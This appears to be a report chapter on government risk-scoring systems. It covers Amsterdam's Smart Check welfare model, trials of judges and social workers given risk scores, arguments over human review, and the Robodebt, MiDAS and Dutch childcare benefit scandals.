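Amsterdam was unusually open with Lighthouse Reports, handing over the model, code and documents at once, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The reporters instead sent their tests to the city, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement, which the newsroom believes was a first.

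These totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, citizenship and parenthood, but not combinations of them, so they could not show whether the model disadvantaged migrant women in particular, for example. The reporters also had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign of tampering. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its own results. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall picture was the same, but small differences between groups are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

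### Whether the city should have tried

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, however, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control.

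The council had asked the city to stop, but the city used its advice to improve the model instead, and the designers removed age and some other inputs. The account on openresearch.amsterdam presents this as meaningful participation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But the argument that the model was disproportionate was not merely emotional, since the model would process personal data on about 97 honest people for every 3 cheats. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application, and that better screening would mean fewer home visits.

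Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. In the official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) wrote that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly and that the city was preparing a new one. The decision does not mention Smart Check.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for nationality could leave it biased against migrant women, and that correcting for that could leave it biased against migrant women in certain postcodes. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He would rather see an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it.

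His point about ever smaller groups is correct, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that it applies to caseworkers too. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. This is a strong argument against treating the old process as the safe choice, but it doesn't justify the model, which in the pilot was no fairer than the caseworkers and led to more investigations.

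De Koning wanted about another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that officials had told the council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker thought the money might have paid for more personal contact with residents. The model would have recovered its cost in about three months if the projected savings had been real, but the city had little reason to expect them because the model's hit rate was no better than that of caseworkers.

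Bodaar ruled out any further use of AI to assess welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

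## Experiments on officials who are shown a score

Most courts and agencies show the score to an official, who makes the decision, whereas Amsterdam's pilot replaced the caseworkers' first screening with a model. They usually argue that the official will catch the score's mistakes and that the score will improve the official's judgement. Researchers can test both claims by showing officials the score in some cases and not in others.

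### A pretrial score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person can leave without paying, on a "signature bond", or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table based on age and criminal record, scores the chance of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what it calls the first field experiment of its kind, in which researchers chose at random which cases came with the PSA.

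In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. About 18% of the defendants missed a court date, 25% committed a new crime and 5% a violent one.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
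| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA moved the judge a little closer to its recommendations but did not change the overall use of cash bail. It is harder to tell whether the decisions also improved, because nobody knows how people who had to pay would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 750 people on signature bonds in each half. Without the score, 590 of those released stay out of trouble and 160 do not. With the score, 600 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so with the score the judge must have needlessly required bail from about 10 fewer people. By the same reasoning, the judge required bail from about 10 more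 people who would have got into trouble. The total number of mistakes is still unknown, but the judge made about 20 fewer with the score.

In Dane County, the judge's error rates with and without the PSA were statistically indistinguishable for all three outcomes.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on what the results would have been. Following every PSA recommendation would have produced a higher share of false positives than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. Llama 3, a language model far weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

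So the judge did correct some of the PSA's errors, but much of the difference comes from the formula's threshold. The formula recommended bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from about 25%. If only 5% will commit a violent crime, then even if both ranked defendants perfectly by risk, bail is needless for about 31% of all defendants under the formula and 20% under the judge. The county could have fixed that gap by raising the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge was better at identifying which defendants were riskier.

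Whether the judge or the formula does better also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed case. A court that requires bail from anyone with a 20% chance of violence treats needless bail as a quarter as bad as a missed case, and the trial gives no clear answer for that court.

A single judge handled the trial's cases, both with and without the PSA. If the judge learned from the PSA and applied those lessons to cases without it, the comparison would understate the PSA's effect.

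### Child protection scores

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They choose about 30%. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a trial there in which the teams saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for some families, picked at random. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

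The score came from a statistical model trained on about 500,000 past referrals. It reflected the predicted chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model's inputs included the family's history but not the new allegation, and the workers could look up nearly all of them. The workers were free to ignore the score, but wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

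Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which avoids using the agency's own decisions as labels.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
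| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the score had no effect. All six outcomes improved, but none of the improvements is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own. For injuries, the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that combines the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them, and a plain count of separate visits gives *p* = 0.10. The result is encouraging, though a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

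Oddly, the workers did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated as many children as before, and no larger a share of the high scorers, but they picked different children. Investigators, who never saw the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's past let the workers concentrate on the new allegation. If so, any prominent reminder of that history might have worked as well as a number, and they concede that they cannot rule this out.

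The results on race are based on few children, since only 170 in the trial were Black. Among control-group children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others. Access to the score nearly eliminated this gap, but some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by at least half, though this could be due to chance. A software error had led earlier versions of the paper to report the reduction as highly significant.

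Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) have since reported a second trial, from Northampton County, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. They randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. In this trial, supervisors did act on the score. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps widened.

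Both trials favour showing the score, but through different mechanisms and on different measures. A fall in new reports is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries, because a child in foster care has less contact with the parents whom people might report. In Colorado, new reports fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Trials last a year or two, but the effects of laws that introduce scores can be tracked for much longer. In June 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a pretrial risk score, and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By early 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior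 ways."

The initial rise may have had little to do with prediction. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that Kentucky judges already had the scores before the law and used them in about 80% of cases. The law added a recommendation. Albright compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff, where judges were advised to be lenient, with cases just above it, before and after the law. Allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

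Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A score gives a judge no new information about them, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone without a recommendation takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the tool's designers. The same incentive could lead judges to detain people they would rather release, if the tool recommended detention.

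Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to send fewer people to prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) detected no fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

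According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants. Virginia's table added 13 points for being under 30, but 9 for having been imprisoned five or more times as an adult. On race, Stevenson and Doleac found no effect across the state, though sentences for Black defendants rose relative to others' in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

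### When officials override a score

The evidence on bail suggests that most judges had not learned which scores to ignore. If they had, using the scores less over time would be harmless or even good. As noted earlier, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They also report that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. On average, then, whatever the judges saw in the courtroom did not improve the prediction. About a tenth of the judges did at least as well as the algorithm, so a court might gain by identifying them before restricting everyone's discretion.

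Officials can also override a neutral score more often for one group than another, which makes its use unfair. Suppose a tool recommends leniency for 100 white and 100 Black defendants with the same risk, and judges follow it for 80 of the white defendants and 60 of the Black ones. Black defendants would be twice as likely to lose the benefit of the recommendation, but an audit of the tool would not detect the disparity. One version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges were more likely to follow recommendations of leniency for white defendants. Riley (2024), summarising research on pretrial scores, also suggests that overrides may more often favour white defendants and penalise Black and Latino ones.

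Some overrides that look like poor predictions are defensible decisions. Youth raises the chance of reoffending, but many people think it reduces blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the risk score. Racial gaps might have grown slightly, and the largest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23 relative to older defendants. Sparing young defendants counts as a mistake if judges are assessed only on prediction, and rearrest data alone cannot show whether a judge was merciful or careless. The 90% figure therefore includes judges who predicted badly and perhaps some who had another aim.

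### When officials follow a score too readily

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the opposite failure, in which someone accepts a wrong score they could have caught. Most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory studies. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. Even participants who saw the tool's prediction were less accurate than the tool. They also could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own. Seeing the score tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

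Showing people the reasons for a prediction does not reliably help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Online participants are a poor stand-in for judges, partly because they saw only a written description. They had almost no information that the tool lacked, so they could hardly have improved on it except by luck. They also had no career to protect and no defendant in front of them. Experiments with real judges avoid some of these problems. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant. Adding a risk score made the judges less likely to choose prison if the defendant was fairly affluent, but more likely if he was poor.

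Real child protection workers were harder to mislead. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score to screen reports of neglect since August 2016. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) recounts that De-Arteaga and colleagues found screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The screeners had read the allegation and could open the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

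Most field experiments so far come from courts and child protection, and fraud examiners often have less information to work with. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that over-reliance on fraud scores is a predictable result of working under pressure, and that agencies should use pilots to check for it.

### Two answers from the same county

Studies of Allegheny's records have also produced apparently opposite findings about race. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the cases with the highest scores. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20%, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. In this comparison, the screeners seem to correct for bias in the tool.

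Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the change, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and 6 points more likely among children with the same score. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points and the gap among children with the same score by 3.1. It also cut the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or about half. These figures suggest that the tool can reduce the effect of human bias.

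Both findings can be right. The tool alone would have had the largest gap, people alone had a smaller one, and the two together had the smallest. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with the two together, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared people alone with the two together. Which comparison matters depends on the agency's choice, and few agencies are choosing between a score with human review and a score without it. For a county that has no tool yet, the relevant comparison is between decisions before and after a tool is introduced.

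It is also less certain, because other things may have changed in 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly address this by using reports of abuse, which the law required the county to investigate with or without a score, and the result for removals holds up. But De-Arteaga and colleagues, using earlier data, found no change in disparities after the county introduced the tool. Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable.

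Most of the reduction came from high scores, for which the county's software recommends an investigation by default and screeners need a supervisor to override it. A default can narrow a gap by pushing both groups towards the same rate. If screeners had investigated 70% of high-scoring white children and 80% of high-scoring Black children, and the default raised both to 90%, the gap would close because investigations rose more for white children. That would be an improvement only if the extra investigations helped. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and missed cases both fell for Black and white children, but they define these errors by later removals, which are decisions by the same child protection system.

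### Why the studies disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a score predicts well, whether it predicts better than an official, and whether officials decide better when they have it. A score can predict better than most judges without improving their decisions, because judges may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. They conclude from their review that scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

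A tool bases its prediction on recorded facts. An official has those facts too, but is also influenced by things that nobody recorded. Some of these are informative, such as a threat made in court, and some are misleading, such as a defendant's manner or the official's own tiredness. Laboratory studies remove most of the informative ones, so they tend to make human judgement look useless. Field studies keep them, but researchers then have to estimate what would have happened with the people whom officials detained if they had been released.

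This may also explain why child protection trials look better than pretrial ones. The PSA summarizes a defendant's age and criminal record, which a judge can read in a minute or two. The Colorado model summarized years of scattered entries about every member of a household, which a team would otherwise have had to search before deciding in minutes. A summary is more useful when the file is long, and the model's benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took the team at least 15 minutes to discuss. The Colorado workers also decided in groups and had information about the new allegation that the model lacked, and either could have made the score easier to use well. These explanations are plausible but untested, since no trial has varied these conditions.

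### Is human review a safeguard?

Many policies allow a government to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Green reviewed 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that they make matters worse:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
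3. The requirement therefore offers false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool that it could not otherwise justify, and when something goes wrong, blame falls on the official who signed off the decision.
4. An agency should therefore have to show, before it uses a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

The second step is too strong as a general claim. The Dane County judge avoided needless bail that the PSA recommended, and Allegheny's screeners followed wrong scores less often. But Green's conclusion also follows from a weaker premise. If review works in some places and is no better than random in others, the public learns very little from knowing that a reviewer is present, and an agency that relies on review should have to test it.

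Defenders of review reply that agencies can design it better, for example by having officials record their own view before they see the score. The Colorado teams came close to this by reading out the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score. Dutch probation software, by contrast, showed the score just before prompting officials for an assessment.

An agency can also hide the score altogether and mix in random cases, as the British benefit department does with advances. A caseworker who can't tell the flagged claims from the random ones cannot defer to the flag. The agency could also measure deference directly. Suppose caseworkers refuse 30% of flagged claims when they don't know about the flag, and 40% of similar claims when they do. The extra 10 percentage points come from the flag. But officials who never see the score cannot use it in the way the Colorado teams seem to have done,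 so hiding it makes most sense where the score was needed only to select the case.

A third design withholds only the predictions that a model is unsure about, so that officials decide those cases unaided. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model predicts 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. With a cutoff of 0.9, the software would withhold every prediction between about 32% and 68%.

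This rule can burden some groups more than others. Predictions are often less certain for groups with few or patchy records. If 400 of 1,000 migrants and 200 of 1,000 natives have predictions in the withheld range, migrants will be twice as likely to get an unaided decision and face any delay and prejudice that result. Sargeant and colleagues also question the assumption that officials do better alone when a prediction is uncertain, since they have no more information about the future than the model does. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend under British equality law, but leave open whether it improves decisions, because people often misread warnings about uncertainty.

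A further problem with withholding the most uncertain predictions is that, for fraud scores, it would hide the claims the model is meant to find. Where fraud is rare, a typical claim might have a 2% chance of being fraudulent and an entropy of 0.14, while one of the riskiest might have a 30% chance and an entropy of 0.88. Entropy also does not distinguish a perfectly calibrated 30% estimate from one based on too few similar people to be reliable, which is where a reviewer most needs a warning.

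## Inquiries into large-scale wrongful accusations

The officials in those experiments could reject a score before anyone lost money or liberty. During the 2010s, agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people of cheating or owing money, either letting software decide alone or giving officials rules that made a real check nearly impossible. Lawsuits and public inquiries later forced the release of internal documents, so it is clearer who decided what in these cases than in most systems in use. Only the Dutch scandal involved a trained model, while the Australian and Michigan systems relied on data matching and fixed rules.

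### Robodebt: an average used as proof

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. According to the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Staff used to take about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact each person, and ask the employer for exact pay details if the records still didn't match. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the person and, if it got no acceptable explanation, used income averaging, which meant dividing the income reported by the employer evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

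Australian benefits depend on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims the benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income.

1. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 in the tax year, which runs from July to June.
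2. The department divides this by 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
3. On an income of $1,000, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $50.
4. She received $500, so she appears to have been overpaid by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights.
5. The department adds a 10% penalty and demands $6,435.

Averaging a claimant's yearly income can make her appear to owe a debt when she owes nothing. These errors don't cancel out over many claimants, because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning less than their yearly average. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation that averaging is especially unreliable for students, since the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

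Deanna Amato was one of those students. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in her court case, records that she earned $24,811 at a café in the 2011–12 tax year, began a full-time course in February 2012 and claimed a student benefit from March. The department spread her earnings over the whole year, at about $950 a fortnight. It then said she owed $2,754, nearly all of the $2,882 it had paid her for those months. After she sued, it recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

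A human compliance officer made the decision about Amato but could do little to discover the truth. In February 2018 the officer ran the first calculation, checked the department's records, left two phone messages, and applied the average just over 27 hours after starting. The department instructed officers to treat the average as accurate enough if nobody explained the mismatch. It also barred them from using the income a person had originally reported unless they could verify it in conversation with that person.

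Amato first heard of the debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) says the department had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived. She had stopped claiming benefits, so she had no duty to tell the department she had moved.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that under Robodebt the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but Robodebt has no reliable error rate because the department never collected the pay records that would have shown how many. About 202,000 other people in the same class action had debts that the department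 had mostly calculated from payslips and bank statements, and the judge thought their legal claims were weak.

### The legal advice on averaging

The government received repeated warnings that averaging was unlawful:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not fit the law.
- In February 2015, a memo told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.
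- By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department neither appealed nor stopped.
- In August 2018, outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the practice was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion. The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later.

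The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, they also sent him the 2014 opinion, with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his report that April, he concluded that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

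Accounts of what officials knew became harsher as investigators obtained more evidence. In 2021 Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but found little proof that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which received more than 958,000 documents from the government, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. It referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court.

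The government has promised to refund or cancel the debts, and paid $112 million in a first settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another $475 million in June 2026, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to about $3,800 each on average. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment.

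Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. But it would have produced the false debt in the example above even if it had worked perfectly. Officials chose to average income, decided that silence was enough to justify a debt, and added the penalty without evidence that the person had misreported anything. They also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

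### MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million, and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how the system turned a mismatch in the records into a finding of fraud:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, looking back as far as six years. It averaged a person's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter. A worker who earned $6,500 in ten weeks and was then unemployed for three would seem to have earned $500 in every week, including the three for which she claimed benefits.
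2. It posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not write, email or phone to tell them to.
3. If the person did not reply, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud.
4. The agency stopped any current benefits and demanded repayment, with a penalty of up to four times the sum. An alleged overpayment of $2,000 could bring a penalty of $8,000.
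5. The person had 30 days to appeal, but the letters gave no factual basis for the finding and often went to the wrong address. Most people learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its helpline.
6. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The first step made the same mistake as Robodebt. MiDAS then went further by inferring fraud from mismatched records, which cannot show the intent that fraud requires. Robodebt letters claimed that people owed a debt, while MiDAS put a finding of dishonesty on people's records, where employers could see it.

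### What the 93% covers

Nearly every account of MiDAS gives its error rate as 93%, a figure that comes from an initial review of about 22,000 fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) instead applied it to more than 50,000 cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the figure describes findings no human had reviewed.

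The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reported that it reversed 85% of them, while a headline that Gilman cites gives 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The agency's breakdown explains the difference:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Reversed |
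|---|---|---|
| First review, software alone | about 22,000 | 93% |
| Full review, software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, staff took some part | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Accusations were wrong less often when staff took part, but the agency still reversed nearly half of those accusations (third row). Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the table does not show how many errors they prevented.

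All these figures are shares of accusations, so 93% wrong means a hit rate of 7%, not a false positive rate of 93%. A reversal means only that the agency withdrew the fraud finding, and some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That figure is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

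### Compensation in Michigan

The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Gilman reports that people lost homes and jobs and that many went bankrupt, but gives the number of bankruptcies as "more than a thousand" in one place and over 11,000 in another.

The Michigan Attorney General (2022) agreed to pay $20 million to settle the main class action. A judge gave final approval fifteen months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. The settlement covers only people whose pay or other assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015. The Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's public policy school, notes that these claimants had waited nearly nine years. A separate $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay before their appeals were decided, was still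 awaiting final approval in April 2025. Two of the contractors who worked on MiDAS settled another case for a combined $180,000.

MiDAS's software went further than Robodebt's by making the legal finding itself. It also worked from bad data, because the agency had transferred old records incorrectly and left out recent paper documents. But managers decided to let it make findings without staff, and the law set the fourfold penalty. The same errors would have done far less damage if the penalty had been modest and the letters had reached people.

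### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare, covering up to 90% for those on low incomes. From 2013 it used a trained model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model learned from past applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect, so it could repeat any bias in those labels. It also used nationality directly, as one input was whether the applicant was Dutch. Applications with high scores went to an official, who did not learn why the model had picked them. (SyRI, which a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was a different system.)

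The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It found that the tax authority had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, and had kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it should have deleted them. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Gilman cites a finding that the tax authority was 3.52 times as likely to identify people of foreign descent for fraud checks, but this figure does not separate the model's effect from the effect of other selection methods.

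Only some of the cases began with the model. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of the parents who used them before establishing whether any particular parent had done wrong. Gilman quotes a parliamentary investigation that criticised officials for assuming "eighty percent of the recipients were fraudsters".

The recovery rule turned small problems into ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid all of her share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance was €9,000, and the parent could prove paying only €800 of her €1,000 share. She would have to repay the full €9,000 because of a €200 gap. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

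A more accurate model would not have prevented this. The flag in the example is correct, since the €200 is missing, and the rule causes the damage. The model's errors and use of nationality affected who was exposed to that rule, which is a serious wrong in itself, but they do not explain the size of the debts.

The government accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, and Gilman notes that it could not show wrongful intent in 94% of cases. This figure is close to Michigan's 93% but has little to do with the software's accuracy, because officials, not the model, had decided that parents acted with intent.

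Gilman also reports that the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care. Debt and distress plausibly contributed, though it is unclear from the total how many children would otherwise have stayed at home.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later. Compensation starts with a standard payment of €30,000, and parents with larger losses can claim more. Gilman reports long delays, during which families' debts kept growing.

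### From a single error to mass harm

The three agencies used different software, but the cases went wrong in similar ways.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence treated as proof | A yearly average | A mismatch, or no reply | A missing receipt, or a suspect childminding agency |
| What the claimant had to do | Find payslips up to five years old | Answer within ten days on a disused account | Prove innocence without knowing what was missing |
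| Cost before an appeal could help | 10% penalty, tax refund taken | Up to fourfold penalty, wages taken | Allowance stopped or reclaimed in full |
| Warning that changed little | About 29 tribunal decisions | Judges' criticism in appeals | National ombudsman's report in 2017 |
| Missing check | No proper evaluation of the pilot | No human review of many findings | No early check on who was being accused |

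Much of the harm in Australia and Michigan arose when people did not respond. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, 600 of every 1,000 people would face a debt calculated by averaging their income, whether or not they owed money. The number of debts therefore depended heavily on how many letters reached their recipients. The IRS has the same weakness because it records unanswered audits as changes to the tax owed, though its audits at least concern recent returns.

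Even claimants who replied faced an unfair task. When Robodebt began, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some claimants did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

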